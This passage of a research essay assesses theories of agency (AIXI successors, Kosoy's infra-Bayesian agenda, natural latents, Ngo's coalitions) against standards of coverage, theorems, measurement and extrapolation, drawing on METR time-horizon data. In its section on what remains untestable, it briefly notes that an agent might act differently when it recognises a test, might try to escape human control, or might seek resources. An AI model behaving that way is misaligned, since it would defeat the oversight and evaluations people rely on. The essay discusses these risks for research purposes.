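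Bravo's expected yield was within the range that had already been tested. In 1952, an American device had yielded about 10 megatons, more than the designers expected from Bravo. But that device's fusion fuel was liquid deuterium, with no lithium, so Bravo's lithium fuel was outside the tested range. Similarly, an AI system no more capable than earlier ones might still be outside a theory's tested range if engineers trained it differently. A more careful proof wouldn't have helped Bravo's designers, because the mistake was in their assumptions.

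Nuclear physicists could also measure one reaction at a time using small amounts of material, and a uranium nucleus behaves the same way in a small pile as in a large one. Agent foundations has no agreed quantity like k that researchers can measure in a weak agent and use to predict what a strong one will do. If researchers found one, Altair's comparison would be much more convincing.

His other example is cosmology, where researchers built a precise theory of the early universe without being able to intervene in it. But they could still observe the early universe's effects. In 1948, Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman predicted that radiation left over from that period would now be about 5 degrees above absolute zero. Astronomers found the radiation in the 1960s, and its temperature is about 2.7 degrees. Cosmology is therefore a good argument for working without experiments on the thing itself,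 but not for working without observations.

### What the agents of 2026 make testable

Altair wrote in August 2025 that he couldn't do experiments on powerful agents "because they don't exist", the same month OpenAI released GPT-5. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a tracker from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives GPT-5 a 50 per cent time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, the estimate rose to about three and a half hours. By May, METR had added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer.

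In the title of its November update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), METR says that AI capabilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that requires judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the results useful.

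A time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long a model works on it. Most of METR's earlier tasks were self-contained problems in software, machine learning and security. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

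The growth rate of models' time horizons is better established than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's own data that models can handle only much shorter tasks in real research, and that the gap between their performance on this work and the forecasts is growing.

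Whichever figures are right, researchers can now test a theory of agency on much longer tasks than they could when Altair wrote his post. If a model spends a long time on a project that would take a person two working days, researchers can infer its goal from the first part of its work and check whether that goal predicts the rest. They can also check whether the model starts to pursue one part of the project at the expense of the whole, which was one of Emmy's problems.

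Successive models also provide something like Fermi's smaller piles. A theorist could fit her theory to models with horizons below an hour, write down its predictions for models with horizons of several hours, and compare the errors. If the errors grow with capability, the theory's record on weak agents makes it look more reliable than it will be for strong ones. Errors that stay small across several generations are some reason to trust the theory for the next generation, though less for an agent built in a completely new way.

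### What remains untestable

Companies keep some of their most capable models for internal use, so outsiders can't test their theories on them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the speed-up came from unreleased models, which finished training between July and October. It also reports METR's estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. If that continues, outsiders will have less time to test a theory on each generation before the next one arrives.

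Even if researchers have access to an agent, good test results might only show how it acts under observation, because an agent that can recognise a test may behave differently outside it. Researchers also can't safely let a powerful agent try to escape human control to find out whether it would succeed. Altair wants to know what share of AI systems would show instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same useful things, such as resources. Researchers can look for this in weak agents, but a weak agent may leave resources alone only because it has no way to get them.

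A theory might be the only guide to agents that cannot be tested first. The anonymous critic of Altair's post would not trust it for those agents if it didn't cover people and current AI, but that is slightly too strict. We can place some trust in a theorem without a record of predictions if engineers can make sure that a machine meets the theorem's assumptions, as they can with a one-time pad. Nobody can yet do that for a powerful agent. A theory of powerful agents should also predict something we can measure in weaker ones. A defender of Altair might reply that some things happen only above a threshold, so weak agents wouldn't show them. But the theory should at least predict how far those agents are from the threshold. The theory of chain reactions, which also have a threshold, correctly predicted how many neutrons Fermi's group would count in piles that never reached it.

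## Applying the checks to the theories now on offer

Four research programmes are developed enough to check: the theories descended from AIXI, Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, John Wentworth and David Lorell's work on natural latents, and Richard Ngo's proposal to treat agents as coalitions of smaller agents. The AIXI theories and Kosoy's agenda are mostly about how an ideal agent should learn and choose. Wentworth and Lorell study which concepts different agents will share, and Ngo studies what agents are made of.

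### Universal artificial intelligence after AIXI

The main result behind AIXI is a guarantee about prediction. AIXI's error at each step is the sum, over all possible observations, of the squared difference between the probability it assigned and the true probability. Hutter proved that the expected total error over all steps is at most about 0.69 × log₂(1/w), where w is the weight AIXI assigned to the true world at the start. If w is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, roughly the weight of a world with a 100-bit program, the expected total is at most about 69, whether the agent runs for a thousand steps or a billion.

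The guarantee applies only if the true world is among the agent's hypotheses, a condition called having a grain of truth. This condition is hard to meet when the world contains other agents. Suppose two players each list the strategies the other might follow and work out the best reply to that list. One player's best reply may be missing from the other's list. Adding it changes the other player's beliefs and therefore her best reply, which may now be missing from the first player's list.

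*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, solves this problem for ideal agents. They prove that a predictor can give consistent answers even about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor. Their agent also predicts its own actions, so it treats itself as part of the universe, as Emmy has to.

This affects which choices count as rational. Suppose two copies of a program must each decide whether to cooperate. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. Standard game theory recommends not cooperating, because that scores higher whatever the other copy does. An embedded agent treats its own choice as evidence about its copy's choice. If it thinks the copy will match its choice with probability p, it expects 3p points from cooperating and p + 5(1 − p) from refusing,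 so it cooperates when p is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Philosophers disagree about whether one's own choice should count as evidence, so not everyone will accept this part of the theory as a norm.

Meulemans and colleagues accept that their agents can't run on any computer and that a practical approximation would probably lack the grain of truth. All the agents must also share the same idealised source of answers, which in effect arranges their agreement in advance. How an agent could safely rewrite its own goals remains open. AIXI can also get stuck obeying a pointless rule in case breaking it leads to hell. This problem may be worse for an embedded agent, which can take the fact that it is breaking the rule as evidence that it lives in a bad universe.

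Wyeth and Hutter are more hopeful about computing a related agent, reflective AIXI, because a randomised procedure can approach its behaviour if it runs for long enough. They also found a partial fix for the version of AIXI that can fail to learn a world that repeats the agent's last action. That version's probabilities can add up to less than 1 because some programs stop producing output. Rescaling them to add up to 1 lets the agent learn any deterministic world that keeps producing observations whatever the agent does. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the fix extends to worlds that involve chance.

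Some researchers have tried to approximate the ideal predictor with a neural network. In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025), Bloem generated about 20 million strings by passing noise through randomly initialised networks, often several in succession, and trained transformers to predict them. Without further training, the transformers predicted Wikipedia, a German book and computer code better than a simple statistical model that used up to five preceding characters, and larger transformers did better than smaller ones.

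However, the simple model did better on most of the artificial test sets. One of these consisted of six random bits followed by the same bits in reverse, over and over. A very short program can describe that pattern, so a good approximation to the ideal predictor should learn it quickly. Bloem concedes that calling the method "universal" is a slight overstatement. His experiment supports the idea that training on random computations helps with real data, but the transformers had no goals and took no actions.

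Approximation is riskier for an agent that plans, because the agent heads for situations its predictor is too optimistic about. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, calculates how much the errors can grow. If the predictor falls short of the ideal one by only 0.001 bits per episode on its training data, its squared differences from the ideal predictions add up to at most 0.0007 on average. But if the true world had a starting weight of one in a thousand, and the agent reaches some situations up to ten times as often as the training data did, the limit is 10 × 1,000 times higher, or about 7. Suwandi proves that infinitely many worlds produce errors of roughly this size, so a better proof couldn't lower the limit much.

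One proposed safeguard is for the agent to hand control to a mentor when its expected reward crosses a threshold. Suwandi shows how to set the threshold cautiously enough that an approximate agent always hands over control when the ideal one would. But he gives an example in which two agents hand over control at the same moments and only one avoids the harmful event.

This programme does best on theorems. Its definitions are exact, but they depend on the choice of reference machine, as does Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. No real agent satisfies the assumptions of its main guarantees. The programme also offers no procedure for finding the agents in a physical system or working out what they want, so it has hardly been tested on classification.

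### Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda

Kosoy, a mathematician at the Technion, wants every definition of a good agent to come with a regret bound. Regret is the gap between how well the agent does and how well it could have done if it had known from the start what it had to learn. A regret bound is a proof that this gap is small, or that it shrinks towards zero as the agent gets more time to learn. AIXI, which may never lose its false belief in hell, has no such general guarantee.

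Some situations rule out such a guarantee for any agent. Suppose one of two doors leads to a reward and the other to certain death, and the agent can't tell which is which. Whatever it does, it does terribly in some possible world. Kosoy calls these situations traps. One of her answers is to let the agent ask an adviser who knows enough to avoid them, and she proved a regret bound for a design of this sort in 2019.

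She also has to deal with Emmy's problem that an agent can't hold an accurate description of its whole world. Her answer is infra-Bayesianism, which she developed with Alexander Appel. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability to everything the agent might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, so it can describe one part of the world and leave the rest open. If Emmy believes that a lift always comes within a minute of her pressing the button but has no opinion about who will be in it, her hypothesis is the set of all distributions in which the lift always comes within a minute.

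The agent judges each policy by its worst expected utility over the set. Suppose the walker with the umbrella knows only that the chance of rain is between 20 and 60 per cent. With her original utilities, taking the umbrella is worth 5 in any weather, and leaving it is worth between 4 and 8, depending on the chance of rain. She takes it, because 5 is better than the worst case of 4. A Bayesian who settled on 40 per cent would leave it at home, because leaving it would be worth 6.

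This may seem too cautious, but it makes a guarantee possible without a full description of the world. For a policy π and a hypothesis H, the regret is

max over π′ of V(π′, H) − V(π, H),

where V(π, H) is the policy's worst expected utility over the distributions in H. The agent should have low regret for every true hypothesis it is able to consider. How much this is worth depends on how informative those hypotheses are. If Emmy's only true hypothesis allows anything at all to happen, every policy has the same worst case, so her regret is zero however foolishly she acts.

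In 2024 Kosoy proved regret bounds for agents that repeatedly choose among options while knowing only partly how likely each outcome is. The bounds hold even if an adversary picks the worst probabilities the hypothesis allows. In 2025 Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to some tasks where actions change the agent's situation. Both results improve on theories that assume the agent's hypotheses include the exact truth, but Appel and Kosoy didn't try to make the learning computationally efficient.

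Kosoy's recent papers on predicting sequences do address efficiency. In *Stringological sequence prediction I* (2026), she observes that few known methods are fast, have a strong proven limit on their mistakes, and predict rich classes of patterned sequences almost perfectly in the long run, all at once. Solomonoff's predictor meets the last two requirements, but no computer can run it. Neural networks are fast enough to use and predict text extremely well, but there are hardly any proven limits on their mistakes.

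In the sequence 0110100110010110…, with positions numbered from 0, each symbol is 0 if its position written in binary has an even number of 1s, and 1 if it has an odd number. A machine with only two internal states can compute this, so the sequence is very simple by one of Kosoy's measures. For highly compressible sequences like this one, her limit on the number of mistakes in the first n symbols grows like (log n)², while an older predictor's guarantee grows like n/√log n. If n is a million, these come to about 400 and 224,000, ignoring constant factors.

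That measure has a weakness like AIXI's, because a sequence that looks simple when positions are in base 2 can look complicated in base 3. Kosoy calls this a serious issue and offers a measure that avoids it, the size of the smallest set of instructions that builds the sequence by joining shorter pieces. Her predictor for this measure uses the same kind of compression as ZIP files. This second measure better meets Wyeth's standard that arbitrary choices shouldn't matter much.

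The later papers suggest that it may be hard for one predictor to cover many patterns while using little time and memory. *Stringological sequence prediction II* (2026) gives a reasonably fast predictor for a broader class of patterns, but no useful limit on how much memory it needs. In *Stringological sequence prediction III*, Kosoy (2026) gives a predictor that uses very little time and memory on suitable sequences but recognises fewer patterns. She leaves open whether this tradeoff is unavoidable.

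These theorems are about algorithms that a computer could run, whereas no computer could run AIXI. But they cover only deterministic sequences that the predictor can't influence, so the papers don't yet provide an efficient agent.

Kosoy has proposed a way to measure how strongly a system pursues a goal. The score is based on the chance that a policy picked at random, with simpler policies more likely to be picked, does at least as well at the goal as the system does. A chance of 1 in 1,024 gives a score of 10 bits. Nobody can calculate the exact score for a real system, and the score depends on how one measures simplicity. It also requires a candidate goal, though one could compare scores across many goals and favour the simple ones with high scores.

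Her 2021 account of agents inside physics doesn't allow an agent to prefer that the universe run fewer computations. As she pointed out, such an agent can't want someone to stop a simulation because the people in it are suffering. Many people do want things like that, so a theory of human values would have to drop the restriction.

Kosoy's agenda covers more of Emmy's problems than AIXI does, and the conditions of its theorems are clear. But it makes little use of cases we judge by intuition, such as bacteria and companies, and it hasn't produced predictions about real systems that could count against it. Kosoy could fairly answer that she is mainly trying to design agents with guarantees, and a regret bound is a sensible standard for that.

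### Natural latents

A latent variable is something not directly observed, such as the bias of a coin, that a model uses to explain observations. Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents* (2025) asks when one agent can be sure that its latent variables correspond to something in another agent's model. This matters for Wentworth's question about human values because it is hard to give a machine a goal about trees if nothing in its world model corresponds to trees.

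A latent variable is natural over two parts of the world if it meets two conditions.

- **Mediation:** once you know the variable, neither part tells you anything more about the other.
- **Redundancy:** either part alone is enough to work out the variable.

Suppose a coin lands heads either 30 or 70 per cent of the time, and Alice and Bob each model two batches of 1,000 tosses. Alice's latent variable is the type of coin. The batches are independent given the type, so the type mediates between them. Either batch reveals the type almost with certainty, so the type is also redundant. Bob, who has never thought about types of coin, uses the number of heads in the first batch as his latent variable. This number also mediates, because once it is known, the order of the tosses adds no information about the second batch. Alice can still translate Bob's variable into hers. If his is 304, her coin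 is almost certainly the 30 per cent type.

The theorem is that this always works if Alice and Bob agree in their predictions of the observations, Alice's variable is natural, and Bob's mediates. Because Bob's variable mediates, the two parts are independent given it. Because Alice's variable is natural, it is a function of each part, so it must be independent of itself given Bob's variable. Only a constant can be independent of itself, so Bob's variable determines Alice's.

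The result also holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met. If the two parts share up to ε bits of information given Bob's variable, and each part leaves up to δ bits of uncertainty about Alice's variable, then Bob's variable leaves at most ε + 2δ bits of uncertainty about Alice's. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem lacks this strength.

Now suppose each batch is a single toss. The type of coin still mediates between the tosses, but one toss leaves 0.88 bits of uncertainty about the type. Bob can explain the pair using the first toss as his latent variable, which the second toss matches 58 per cent of the time. He and Alice make the same predictions, but his variable identifies hers, the type of coin, only 70 per cent of the time. According to *Natural Latents*, the two conditions are both necessary and sufficient to guarantee translation.

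Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a long critique of Wentworth's work on abstraction in March 2023. They complained that he hadn't defined some of his main concepts, that his theorems fell well short of showing that different minds converge on the same abstractions, and that there was little experimental evidence. They were criticising theorems that came before natural latents, which resolve part of the complaint. The conditions are now exact, and the main theorem has a clear proof and allows for error.

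The claim about convergence is still much weaker than the theorem. *Natural Latents* suggests that a system will tend to represent natural latents if it has limited room to pass on information, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates. Similarly, a system that can't rely on any single input should tend to track them, because a natural latent is the largest variable that each part reveals. These reasons are plausible, but they don't prove that evolution or training will produce such systems. Somebody also has to choose how to divide the world into parts, and a different division can have different natural latents or none.

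Later experiments on neural networks give indirect support. Minyoung Huh and colleagues reported in 2024 that the more capable a language model is, the more its representations resemble those of vision models. But the similarity reached only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and they left open whether that is a lot. In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues learned to translate between different networks' numerical representations of text without any matched examples. Their best translations were very close to the true representations, which is encouraging for translation between world models. But neither team tested whether the shared features satisfied mediation and redundancy, and the networks may resemble one another because people trained them on similar data.

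The theory is promising for extrapolation. Suppose a machine replaces its old physics with a better one. If the old and new physics make the same predictions about two parts of the world, and the new physics' variables explain everything that connects those parts, then any concept that was natural over them can be recovered from the new physics. This might help with Soares and Fallenstein's problem of finding diamonds in a quantum model. However, a very capable machine would often predict things that people can't, so the theorem's assumption of equal predictions would fail in the cases where people most need a translation.

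The theory of natural latents doesn't define an agent or a goal, so it can't classify E. coli. That is a gap in coverage but not an error, since Wentworth treats abstraction as one part of a larger theory.

### Ngo's agents made of agents

In 2025 Ngo proposed looking for a "scale-free" theory of agency, one that applies at many levels, from the parts of a mind to a company or a country. He suggests that an agent is a coalition of smaller cooperating agents rather than a single set of beliefs and goals. He thinks goals often fail because they conflict with one another, and that any goal able to learn from experience will develop ways to avoid or win those conflicts. Expected utility theory can describe bargaining between separate agents, but it treats each agent as undivided. Active inference, the account of action based on the free energy principle, can describe an agent with several goals,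 but Ngo doesn't think it yet explains how those goals bargain.

He hasn't proved a main result, so we can only check what existing mathematics implies. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if a group and all its members maximise expected utility, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of theirs. Suppose one part of a woman values each hour of work at 2, and another part values each hour of rest at 1. If she has ten hours to divide, the sum is highest when she works for all ten. If the part that wants rest claims to value each hour at 3, she rests for all ten instead, so both parts have a reason to exaggerate.

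Ngo draws on geometric rationality, a set of ideas from Scott Garrabrant that involves multiplying utilities instead of adding them. The product 2 × work × rest is highest when each gets five hours, and neither part gains by multiplying the utilities it reports by some number. A part can still gain from subtler lies, such as hiding that it benefits less and less from each extra hour.

The product also creates a problem for a scale-free theory. If the woman can't divide the day, giving it all to either part makes the product zero. Tossing a coin gives both parts a positive expected utility, so the coalition strictly prefers the coin to either outcome. No expected utility maximiser would, because a gamble can't be better than its best possible outcome. So if the parts are expected utility maximisers, the coalition is a different kind of thing from its parts.

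*Hierarchical Agency* gives a good standard for this. A formalism should treat wholes and parts as the same type of object, that type should represent intentions, and the formalism should be expressive enough for real situations. A system in which agents vote and produce a contract would fail, because a contract isn't an agent. Ngo could meet the standard by making the parts coalitions too, but he would then have to explain what the smallest coalitions are.

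Ngo's approach might also help with the two banknotes. One subagent could work out the value of taking five dollars and another the value of taking ten. Whether this solves the problem depends on how the subagents reason about each other, and Ngo hopes a finished theory would specify the right relationship between them.

He has also suggested that agents need subagents to be robust in hard domains, especially where they have to invent new concepts. AIXI shows that this can't hold for every conceivable agent, but it isn't a decisive counterexample, because its hypotheses already include every computable world and it never has to invent anything. A fair test would give learners with and without competing parts the same computing power and compare them on tasks whose concepts are new to both.

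One critic expects a simple scale-free theory to be incomplete. In the critic's view, selection might explain why ants in a colony cooperate, since they survive or die together, and why a company plans ten years ahead if no rival could bankrupt it sooner. But it wouldn't explain how millions of people cooperate to run a country with a space programme. To answer this, Ngo would need to show that the same few principles make predictions at both scales without new assumptions for each.

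Ngo describes his work as the first step of a longer plan, which might eventually let people detect lies by monitoring a machine's subagents. He says he would pursue the theory even if the later steps failed. That is a good reason not to dismiss it for being unfinished, but nobody can yet use it to make a testable prediction.

### How the candidates compare

| Check | AIXI's successors | Kosoy's agenda | Natural latents | Ngo's coalitions |
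|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Ideal learning and choice; no way to find agents | Learning and choice in a world too large to model; a proposed account of goals | Shared concepts only | Very broad aims, few answers |
| Definitions | Exact, but depend on the reference machine | Exact; caution and some limits on goals are disputable | Exact, once someone divides the world into parts | Informal |
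| Theorems | Strong, but no real agent meets the assumptions | Regret bounds in limited settings; efficient prediction without actions | Translation, with room for error | None of its own |
| Measurement | Score depends on the reference machine | Proposed score that nobody can calculate exactly | Conditions are measurable in simple models; no measure of agency | Not faced |
| Classification | Hardly faced | Hardly faced | Not faced for agents | Not faced |
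| Prediction | Mixed results, about learning only | Not faced for real systems | Indirect support from neural networks | Nothing definite to test |
| Extrapolation | Small errors can grow when the agent plans | Conditions are clear but hard to meet | Works while both models predict equally well | Not faced |

People could fairly disagree about how to count checks that haven't been applied to a theory. Someone deciding which research to fund might ignore them, and could reasonably prefer Ngo's untested idea to another refinement of AIXI, but someone deciding whether to trust a powerful machine has to treat them as failures.

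They could also disagree about how much unrealistic assumptions matter. Hutter's defenders can say that AIXI shows what practical agents should approximate, as Shannon's chess player did. Suwandi's result makes that defence harder, because an approximation that looks excellent in training can still mislead an agent that plans with it. But Suwandi also states what a good approximation would need, which critics of AIXI usually don't do.

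The theories are hardest to compare on coverage, because natural latents might become part of one of the others. Someone inspecting a trained network may value natural latents most, while someone designing an agent from scratch may prefer Kosoy's regret bounds. None of the four theories has a tested method for finding the agents in a physical system.
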